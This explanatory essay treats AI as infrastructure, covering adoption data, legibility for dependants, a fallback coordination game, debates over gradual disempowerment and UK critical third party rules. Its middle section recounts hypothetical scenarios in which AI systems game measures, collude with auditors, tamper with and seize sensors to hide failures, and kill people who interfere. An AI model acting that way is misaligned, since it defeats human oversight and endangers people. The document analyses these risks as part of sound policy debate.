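# Governing AI as infrastructure: coordination and legibility at the scale of civilisation

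## What it means for AI to become infrastructure

Infrastructure is a shared system that other activities rely on, such as a water supply, a power grid or the internet. People who use it seldom think about it until it stops working. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do tasks such as writing, forecasting or spotting fraud. It entered most workplaces as a product that organisations could choose whether to buy, but some researchers now describe it as infrastructure. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) calls it a foundational layer of social and economic life. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) treats it as an arrangement of finance, computing capacity and institutions that spans whole economies.

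Calling AI infrastructure matters for governance, meaning the laws, standards, contracts and institutions that steer a technology. Governing a tool mostly means checking it for safety, accuracy and fairness. Herrera would keep those checks but argues that they miss what happens once people have organised their work around a system, when it becomes difficult to leave and regulators react too late to change its course. A model that passes every test can still be risky for a whole sector to depend on at once.

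*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) divides AI into an infrastructure layer (chips, data centres and energy), a logical layer (models and software) and a social layer (people and organisations using applications). Amazon, Microsoft and Google work in all three. Sabbah and Uziel conclude that no single national or international organisation can cover everything such companies do.

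### Infrastructure as a relation

Herrera's idea of infrastructure draws on the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who spent several years in the 1990s watching biologists use computers. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that something becomes infrastructure only for particular people, in relation to some regular activity, so they asked "when" something is an infrastructure rather than "what" is one. Water pipes, for example, are in the background for a cook making dinner but are what a plumber works on. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, wrote that "one person's infrastructure is another's brick wall" to include people whom a system shuts out, such as a blind person facing a web designed around graphics.

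The two researchers' own case, the Worm Community System, was a failure. It was software for about 1,400 scientists who studied a nematode worm, and its designers built it in close cooperation with some of them. Over three years the researchers interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most never signed on, and many turned to simpler internet tools and then to the World Wide Web. Approval and good design did not make people depend on the system, so surveys that find people like AI may not show that they depend on it.

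By 2002 Star had listed nine properties of infrastructure, and AI already has several of them. It is embedded in other systems, since applications contain models that one company trained and another hosts. It grows on an installed base. Optical fibre followed old railway lines, and AI runs on cloud data centres, networks and power supplies that mostly existed before it. It reaches well beyond any one site. It also arrives in pieces, firm by firm and task by task, without anyone planning the whole.

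AI has other properties of infrastructure only in part. Infrastructure normally works through common standards, and AI's are less developed than the internet's. Sabbah and Uziel point out that the internet's logical layer uses open, shared protocols, while a few firms' proprietary models dominate AI's logical layer and the protocols for connecting AI systems are still emerging. Infrastructure is also "transparent" in Star's sense, meaning that it supports a task without anyone having to think about it. This may be true of AI that an employer has built into other software, but it is hardly true of a chatbot that someone opens to redraft a letter. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of US employees in which one in five did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI tools. This is weak evidence of invisibility, because some of them may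 not follow what management does.

The best-known property of infrastructure in Star's account is that it becomes visible when it breaks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a small example. Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot in Florida, consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions. He thinks his job "would suffer" without it, because he would be shrugging a lot. His customers would notice the loss, but nobody outside the shop would.

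### Three stages and how to tell them apart

People rely on both Walinski's phone and a national power grid, so comparing cases requires finer distinctions than the word "infrastructure" provides. This section uses three stages. AI is an *optional tool* when an organisation can easily do without it. It is a *sector baseline* once firms in a sector assume it in normal work and opting out is costly. It would be *planetary infrastructure* if it supported essential activity in most countries, so that failures and changes crossed borders. These stages are working distinctions and don't come from an established scale. Herrera's criteria are the closest to one. Under them, a system becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, when taking part requires access to it, and when replacing it would cause serious disruption.

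| | Optional tool | Sector baseline | Planetary infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does opting out cost? | Some time or convenience | Customers, contracts or staff, because rivals and clients assume AI | Access to essential services or markets in most countries |
| Do manual skills and fallbacks survive? | Staff still do the task by hand | Some staff could do it, but few practise | Hardly anyone can do it at normal volume |
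| How far does a failure travel? | One team or firm | Many firms in the sector | Across borders and into other sectors |

Each row needs its own kind of evidence. What happens to firms that decline AI or give it up shows the cost of opting out. Switching the system off for a day and seeing how much work gets done tests whether fallbacks survive. Only a real outage, or a very careful map of who supplies whom, can show how far a failure travels.

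An organisation can also be at different stages on different rows. A bank might find AI too costly to abandon but still drill its staff in the manual process every month, which would put it at the baseline stage on cost and the tool stage on fallbacks. It would then be safer than its level of AI use suggests. And because infrastructure is a relation between a technology and its users, the same model can be an optional tool for a novelist and a baseline for a call centre.

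Crowcroft and colleagues make the boldest claim about what people lose by opting out of AI. They expect shortages of energy and network capacity to push suppliers into restricting access, and they think excluded people would lose so much in education, work and public services that the law should recognise access to AI as a civil right. Their argument is about fairness in a future they predict, and they do not measure what people lose today by going without AI.

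### How widely people use AI

The most frequent counts of business AI use come from the United States, where the Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of them said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 the share was about 10%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover AI in any business function, which immediately raised the measured share to 17 or 18%, so the older and newer figures can't be compared directly. The share then rose from 17.3% to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six latest surveys and reports AI use at 40.7% of firms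 with 250 or more employees and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Surveys of people show higher AI use than surveys of businesses. In the Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers used AI in their role, but only 30% did so at least a few times a week and 15% daily. Another tracker put the share of employed adults who use generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at 45.2% in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) also reports the tracker's estimate that such use takes up 6.3% of all working hours.

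In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

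Figures for public services are harder to find. The closest series covers US businesses in health care and social assistance, where Kent Applied puts AI use at 27.6% in early October 2026, up from 18.1% in November 2025. That is slightly above the average for all businesses, but the series is a poor guide to AI use in schools, courts or government offices.

Overall, the US economy still looks closer to the tool stage than to the baseline. Three-quarters of businesses did not report using AI, and they are still operating. Most of the people who could do the work by hand are probably still in their jobs. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey over the winter of 2025–26 reported that AI had not changed their total employment. But headcount is a crude measure of skill, since people can keep their jobs and get out of practice.

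A bigger weakness of all these numbers is that they measure use, which can be low even where dependence is heavy. A fraud filter that checks every payment overnight without an operator adds nothing to the hours that workers spend with generative AI, but if it stopped, the bank might have to stop as well. Case studies are therefore better than surveys for judging whether a particular sector has reached the baseline.

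### Planetary computation

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, coined "planetary-scale computation" for the idea that the world's computing systems form one layered structure, which he named the Stack. Its six layers are Earth (minerals and energy), Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User, and a user may be a person, a robot or a piece of software. Ten years after his book on the Stack appeared, Bratton, in *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation's Next Phase*, expects new systems built for AI to replace every layer. He also sees the structure splitting into rival Chinese, American, Indian and European stacks, so planetary-scale computation need not be unified.

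Bratton offers the Stack as a way to spot patterns. It shows how much lies between a user and the mine or power station at the far end, but it is not evidence that AI has reached the planetary stage. Bratton begins by agreeing with Donald Trump's remark, made shortly after the 2016 election, that computers have left nobody knowing exactly what is going on.

### Legibility

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) studied the same difficulty from the state's side. He wrote that early modern governments knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived, what land they held and what it yielded. Officials responded by reorganising society so that they could understand it. They gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and measures, and drew up land registers. Scott called this making a society *legible*, and its purpose was to make it easier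 to tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellion.

Scott's model case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent a line of assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with the nail for its size, then subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to count the trees in each class. From these counts, foresters could estimate the timber and revenue of the whole forest. With good enough tables, an official could judge a forest without leaving his office. Scott compares such records to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official, and he warns that a state with the power to remake the land to fit its map can do great harm.

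For AI, legibility runs in the opposite direction. Here it means the degree to which those who depend on a system can find out what it is, what it does, how well it works and why it failed. A *dependant* is any person, firm or state that relies on the system, with or without a contract with the supplier. A hospital that rents a model is a dependant, and so is a patient who has never heard of the company that made it. The abridged map still applies, because dependants need only the information that bears on their own decisions, but what the map includes now depends on their interests.

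*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on city planning, comes close to the same reversal. Software that scores streets or generates designs increasingly influences what planners notice and act on, and a city that treats it as neutral lets market incentives and vendors' default settings shape that influence. Mushkani proposes rights for residents, including notice that a system is in use, documentation they can understand and a way to contest its results.

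Interpretability is separate from making a system legible to those who depend on it. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model lead to which outputs. Even if they succeeded, a hospital that relies on the model might not know that it is inside its scheduling software. The hospital could also know the model's supplier, error rates and alternatives without anyone understanding the model's internals. Interpretability may help most in explaining why a model made a particular mistake.

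### Five questions for a dependant

In practice, AI infrastructure is legible if those who depend on it can get answers to five questions. A small clinic, for example, might depend on an AI service to write up consultations and flag urgent patients.

1. *What do I depend on?* The clinic knows who sold it the service. It also needs to know whose model the service uses and which company's data centres run it.
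2. *What is it doing?* This covers the tasks, the data, any step the software takes without a member of staff approving it, and any change the supplier makes after the sale.
3. *How well does it work?* The useful answer is an error rate for patients like the clinic's own, preferably from somebody other than the seller.
4. *Why did it fail?* After an outage or a bad mistake the clinic needs the cause, and some idea of whether it will happen again.
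5. *What can I use instead?* The answer might be another supplier or a return to pen and paper. How quickly and cheaply the clinic could make the switch is the system's *substitutability*.

The clinic can work out part of this alone, by auditing a sample of its own records or working on paper for a morning. For other parts it relies on suppliers, who may have reasonable grounds for withholding information, because a full account of how a system works can help competitors and sometimes attackers. There are also facts that no single dependent organisation, and perhaps no single supplier, can establish alone, such as how many other clinics the same fault hit that day.

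### Why sensible choices can leave everyone exposed

Good answers would not solve every problem, because a firm that understands its risks perfectly may still stop maintaining its fallback. In a *coordination problem*, each party acts sensibly on its own, but the joint result is worse than one they could have agreed on.

Suppose two rival firms, A and B, use AI from the same supplier, so an outage hits both at once. AI brings each firm a yearly profit of 10. A fallback, consisting of trained staff and a working older system, costs 3 a year. If only one firm has a fallback, it serves the other's urgent customers during outages. The strain costs it an average of 2 a year and limits the other firm's average loss to 1. If neither has a fallback, each loses an average of 4 a year. The table gives A's profit first.

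| | B keeps a fallback | B has no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a fallback | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| A has no fallback | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns more without a fallback: 9 instead of 7 if B keeps one, and 6 instead of 5 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both go without and earn 6 each, although they would earn 7 each if both kept a fallback.

The numbers are invented, but the trap exists whenever *r* < *c* < *L* < *c* + *s*, where *c* is the cost of a fallback, *r* is the loss of an unprotected firm whose rival covers for it, *s* is the strain on the rival that does the covering, and *L* is each firm's loss when neither has a fallback. Here the values are 1 < 3 < 4 < 5. If *L* is smaller than *c*, fallbacks cost more than they save and it makes sense to drop them. Few offices, for example, keep typewriters in case the computers fail. If *L* is larger than *c* + *s*,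 a firm would keep its fallback even when its rival had none, and the rival would rely on it.

Much disagreement about AI and resilience is about which of these ranges a sector is in. This is hard to know because *L* depends on rare events, and a firm that has never had a serious outage will probably underestimate it.

Where this trap exists, a regulator could require both firms to keep a fallback. The firms could also agree that a firm without a fallback must pay the one that covers for it. In this example, any payment above 2 makes keeping a fallback the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Either remedy needs somebody to check that the fallbacks work, which is difficult from outside because a manual procedure that nobody has practised for years looks the same on paper as one that staff rehearse every month. A drill with the AI switched off in both firms on the same day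 would show whether the fallbacks work.

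## The argument that people could stop understanding an economy run by AI

A drill with the AI switched off works only if staff still understand the job well enough to do it themselves. Some AI researchers argue that people could lose that kind of understanding of whole economies, and with it the ability to change their course. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano each published a story in 2021 about how this could happen, and a longer academic argument followed in 2025.

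### The production web

Critch tells his story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). It runs as follows.

1. Competing technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and it replaces them, in some firms up to the chief executive.
2. Firms that hold back lose ground to firms that don't, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
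3. The most automated firms close deals fastest and begin to trade with one another. Before long, companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing need nothing from outside their own network, which is the *production web*. Most of them retire all their human workers on generous terms.
4. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered harm.
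5. Even company directors can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, the factories are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them, so nobody can shut them down. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Nobody in the story builds a system to do harm. Critch also tells a version in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and another in which banks automate to keep up while regulators demand detailed reports. In the banking version, some countries relax their rules to attract the automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. The stricter countries are in the same trap as the two firms that gave up their fallbacks.

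Every version ends the same way because competition drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who leads and even if one person wanders off. Repairing one AI system or shutting down one company might therefore change little. He would also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

One objection is that shareholders need oxygen too, so if each firm's software really served its owners, the firms would stop before the air ran out. The story therefore needs something else to go wrong. The software may pursue goals that differ from the owners', and Critch describes its true objectives as opaque, the product of tuning for productive business practices. Or each firm may do so little damage to a shared resource that its own owners gain by carrying on, although all owners together would prefer a limit. Governments have sometimes solved the second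 problem, as with some kinds of pollution. The story is least detailed on why governments would fail this time and how the factories came to be so well defended.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that, after human-level AI arrived, humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. This estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a model that others could check.

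### Measures that keep looking good

People in Critch's story can see that they are losing control, but in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), everything people can measure looks fine. AI systems run factories, design weapons and invest savings, and soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment on its merits. People instead judge by whether the account balance rises, the product sells or the city survives the war game.

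Some systems cheat early on. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while signals from the city show that all is well. People respond sensibly by penalising any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and adding hundreds of cameras.

Each repair makes cheating harder, but it also trains the systems to bring about a world in which nobody ever reports a problem. This matches a world without problems only while the systems can't tamper with the sensors. By the end of the scenario, machines have built the sensors, communications and bookkeeping systems, and people who take a factory apart find components they can't identify. Some AI auditors never find anything wrong, while others, trained to be sceptical, always find a danger but can't demonstrate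 it in terms people understand. Finally, the machines seize the sensors, make them show good results permanently, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

Nobody understands the whole economy today either, and Christiano grants that most people had got used to this by 2020. But there is usually an engineer who understands a given factory, and an investigator can question her. Whoever introduces AI into a new field also has to learn a lot about it. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI may take over the work of introducing AI as well, which would remove the last people with a reason to understand the field.

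Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He assumed that controlling AI would be somewhat harder than he expected and that society would handle it more competently than he expected, and he placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from slightly strange to unrecognisable. In the story it takes about three, and he found a slower version much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

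### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by explaining why firms and governments served people in the first place, which neither story does. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because every economy, culture and state has needed human work and thought to run. The paper's central claim is that AI could remove this need, which would weaken both kinds of influence even if no AI system sought power.

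Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee because they earn money and because others earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it. If AI does the work, wages shrink and firms have less reason to make what people want.

Cultures have needed people to sustain them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. Software that writes, recommends and reads material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared its conversations online, the text ended up in training data, and another company's model later adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

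States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials use discretion when they apply the law. A government with automated police and AI-generated revenue would have less reason to fear its citizens or to educate them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem to the institution making the correction. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, households could eat, but the state would now have economic power over them when it needed them least. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say. In the severe one, AI operations outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

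### How well the premises hold up

Much of the argument depends on the premise that states treat people better when they need them. The main evidence is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and relies little on taxing its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the case by grouping Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and stating that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have bought loyalty with public jobs and subsidies while allowing little political opposition. They fit the milder outcome better than the severe one. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built beforehand can survive a change in the state's source of income.

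The same paper proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. The tax would protect revenue but make governments rely more on AI for income, which is the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The tax would need firm rules about who receives the money.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions the starting assumptions of Kulveit and colleagues, that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want and that people can still correct them. If institutions serve people less well than that, people have less to lose from AI making them worse, but the elections and courts they would use to resist are also weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

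Employment figures so far give little support to the premise that AI will replace nearly all human work, but they are weaker evidence against it than they seem. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. Human labour is worth more while people do the tasks that limit total output, but it is worth little once hardly any of those tasks are left to share among workers. We would therefore expect a healthy labour market early on whether or not AI eventually replaces nearly all human work.

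The example of pensioners suggests that people could keep political influence after losing their economic role. Pensioners do little paid work but still have a great deal of political weight in most democracies, because they vote. They may be a special case, though, since they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Owning shares in AI companies might also protect people. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to this idea in an interview by citing the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. However, their decline took generations, and they remained comfortable for much of it.

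Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them move towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked organised resistance and policy reversals. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* does neglect this possibility. It explains why resistance would be difficult but says little about what happens when people resist. But conflict might not restore human influence, because a frightened government might automate its police sooner.

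*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the problem starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If AI shapes those values, people may not want to resist. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but research on social media supports a much weaker conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for loss of influence on a smaller scale, in real conversations with chatbots. It suggests a link to the larger argument, because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. But it describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything that happens in a conversation.

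The last premise is that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of regaining it, and notes that dependence need not lead to either. Skills are one means of regaining influence. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a chain that Subramanyam Sahoo proposed in 2026, in which people delegate because they are slow, lose their abilities because they delegate, and then find it harder to resist. A country that kept practising its manual skills could break this chain.

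### AI as normal technology

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, however fast the models improve. They argue that the pace depends on how fast researchers can invent methods, companies can turn them into products, people can learn to use those products, and organisations and laws can adapt.

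Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the medical software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. This is a small example of Christiano's problem, since the measure looked good while the reality was bad, but here people discovered the failure because they could count sepsis cases without the tool.

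Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control as AI becomes much more capable. They think having a person approve every decision won't work, because the person will end up approving decisions without checking them or the firm will lose to a less careful rival. They would rely on audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. A growing share of human work would be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Firms will always be tempted to let AI run larger tasks from end to end, but this makes the work less legible and more prone to error, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the risk will hold firms back. In self-driving cars, for example, Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo and fared worse commercially. Where careless firms don't lose business, regulators can step in, as they did with steamboats and meatpacking.

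Much of the dispute depends on this claim about markets. A firm that loses track of its own systems will suffer for it if failures come quickly and outsiders can trace them to the firm. Car crashes meet both conditions, but neither holds in Critch's and Christiano's stories, where the firms that understand least about their operations report the best results. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently from cars, because it is hard to show which product caused which harm, and that some uses of AI will resemble social media. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission here because fear of falling behind China stops the United States from halting the boom in Christiano's story.

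Slow adoption is a less complete answer to *Gradual Disempowerment* than to predictions of sudden collapse, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument never relied on speed. It gives institutions time, but they can use that time to become more dependent on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about concentrated power and democratic decline, which they consider serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. They decline to predict what follows the world they describe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI that improves its own design would still face obstacles outside the software, such as regulation, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

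In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took up Kapoor and Narayanan's question of whether AI is normal. He accepted their view of the labour market but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that restricting the release of models would buy a few months at most, because rivals catch up, and that governments should instead strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They admitted that this strategy needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and that the US government is bad at all three. The admission weakens their original case, which also relies on institutions adapting in time.

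### Cheaper bargaining

A more hopeful reply is that AI could make coordination easier. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes this argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who reasoned that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone knew who held which rights, the people affected by a nuisance would strike a deal whenever one could leave them all better off. In practice, finding everyone, negotiating and enforcing the result often costs more than the deal is worth.

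Suppose a factory's noise costs each of 10,000 neighbours 30 a year, or 300,000 in total, and quieter machinery would cost 100,000. A deal to install it would create a gain of 200,000. If negotiating and enforcing the deal costs 40 per neighbour, the total of 400,000 exceeds the gain and the noise continues. If AI agents, meaning software that acts on a person's behalf, cut this to 1 per neighbour, the total falls to 10,000 and the deal is worth making. The two firms that dropped their fallbacks could also use cheap agents to write and enforce an agreement that both keep fallbacks.

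The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is interested in the same possibility. In a thesis for one of its research programmes, Obadia (2026) imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and check agreements for their users. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates and better bargaining tools among their possible remedies, so the two camps agree more than their conclusions suggest.

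Lowering the cost of bargaining does not determine who has something to bargain with. The factory pays for the machinery if the neighbours have a right to quiet, and the neighbours pay if the factory has a right to make noise. By Coase's reasoning, they would reach a deal in both cases, but people who had lost their incomes and political influence would do badly out of it. Even when bargaining costs little, a neighbour's agent can understate what quiet is worth and leave the others to pay. One reader on the Cosmos Institute's site, where Krier's essay appeared, objected that rival agents could end up in an arms race with no clear net benefit.

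The production web also depends on fast, cheap deals. In Critch's scenario, firms stop dealing with people because people negotiate slowly. Giving everyone an agent might keep people in the market, provided the agents are loyal and their users can tell. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect the results to depend partly on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent supplied by a shopping platform may have reason to favour that platform, and a user who sees only the agent's recommendations would struggle to notice.

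### What evidence would tell the views apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor would watch how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks and how intensively they use it. The table lists observations, based on these proposals and the disputes above, that would support one side or the other.

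| What to observe | Favours loss of understanding and control | Favours adaptation or better coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work as a share of the economy | It falls for years while output grows | It holds steady as workers move into supervising AI |
| Adoption in high-stakes work | Firms hand over decisions before anyone has tested the systems in real use | Firms expand AI's role only after years of results |
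| Firms that supervise AI poorly | They win customers and investment | They lose customers, insurance or licences |
| Checks that don't rely on AI | Inspectors find large gaps between reports and reality, or can no longer do the checks | Reports match what inspectors find |
| Deals that AI agents negotiate | Large firms gain and outsiders bear the costs | Large, scattered groups win compensation or protection |

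The available figures on use fit slow adoption, but less well than they did. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate that generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours in August 2024. Nordqvist reported a tracker's estimate of 6.3% for May 2026. If the two estimates are comparable, the share rose by at least 80% in 21 months, though it is still small.

Evidence on how markets treat poorly supervised AI would be more informative, because the two sides make opposite predictions about it and testing them wouldn't take decades. Insurers and regulators could compare firms in the same industry now. Independent inspections are the most direct test of Christiano's story, and they are easiest to set up while people still know how to do the work. An inspector who starts later has no trustworthy earlier record for comparison.

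## Banks in the UK and EU that rely on outside AI

Financial regulators in the UK and the EU have started to collect the kind of early records that later inspectors would need. They ask banks which outside companies they rely on, and have gained powers over a few of those companies. The Bank of England gives one reason for this interest in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November. It judges that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that firms' use of the same technologies and providers is tying the financial system more closely together.

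### What UK firms report about outside AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth survey on the subject, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of the respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned against comparing the years directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey have changed.

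Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among the systems that firms rated high in materiality, which is roughly how much a system matters to the business, the outside share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, but firms now give that rating to only about 7% of their systems, down from 16%. Highly material systems from outside suppliers therefore fell from 5.6% of all reported systems to 3.7%. But the total number of systems grew so much that the number of highly material ones still rose. Because the outside share of those grew by about half, the number from outside suppliers must have risen by at least half. This number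 is a better guide to dependence than the share of all systems, because a bank that adds a hundred minor writing tools still relies just as much on the outside model that screens its payments.

The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of all firms reported ten or fewer systems. Because the 53% is a share of systems, not firms, it may describe large banks better than small building societies.

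Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own systems, and that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Because firms rated their own knowledge, some may have overstated how well they understand systems their staff built, but that alone doesn't explain a gap of 53 percentage points.

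Vendor assurance is a weak guide to how often a model is wrong about a bank's own customers, because it comes from the seller. The bank could measure the error rate itself, but DIGIT reports that only about half of the firms that completed the full survey carried out ongoing monitoring, even though 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards. Wraight reports that the most common difficulty firms named in governing AI was applying their usual model checks to vendors' models, which 54% picked.

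These answers put UK finance somewhere between the optional tool and the sector baseline. Nearly every firm in the sample uses AI, but much of that use looks replaceable. Operations and IT account for about 31% of systems, and no other area accounts for more than 11%. DIGIT adds that no more than 9% of firms expected to use AI agents within a year for trades, payments or decisions about customers. The percentages don't show whether a bank could do without the few systems that matter most. Firms expect the exposure to grow, with 40% rating critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern now and 63% doing so for the next one to three years.

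### Critical third parties in the UK

A bank has limited ways to press its cloud supplier for better answers, because it is one of thousands of customers and its rivals use the same supplier. In response, the UK has created a legal category, the *critical third party*, for outside suppliers that regulators oversee directly because many financial firms rely on them.

The Treasury decides which companies to designate as critical third parties. By law, it may designate a company only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (Bank of England, 2024). According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the Treasury generally acts on the recommendation of the Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises the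 soundness of banks and insurers. The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation, and it can remove one that it has designated.

Once the Treasury has designated a company, the regulators can make rules for it, demand information from it and take enforcement action against it. The company must identify and manage risks to the services that the financial system relies on. It must also keep regulators and its financial customers informed during a major incident, which customers could not always count on before. According to Tech Monitor, designated companies must also run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly.

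The companies must also follow six general principles, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that financial firms already follow. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* explains that the first five apply only to a company's "systemic" services to finance, while the sixth applies to everything the company sells. The regulators narrowed the first five after consultation and said they would keep the narrower scope under review.

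The first four companies are Oracle's UK subsidiary and the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Oversight of them began on 13 July 2026. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on the same four providers for their infrastructure, as The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* reports.

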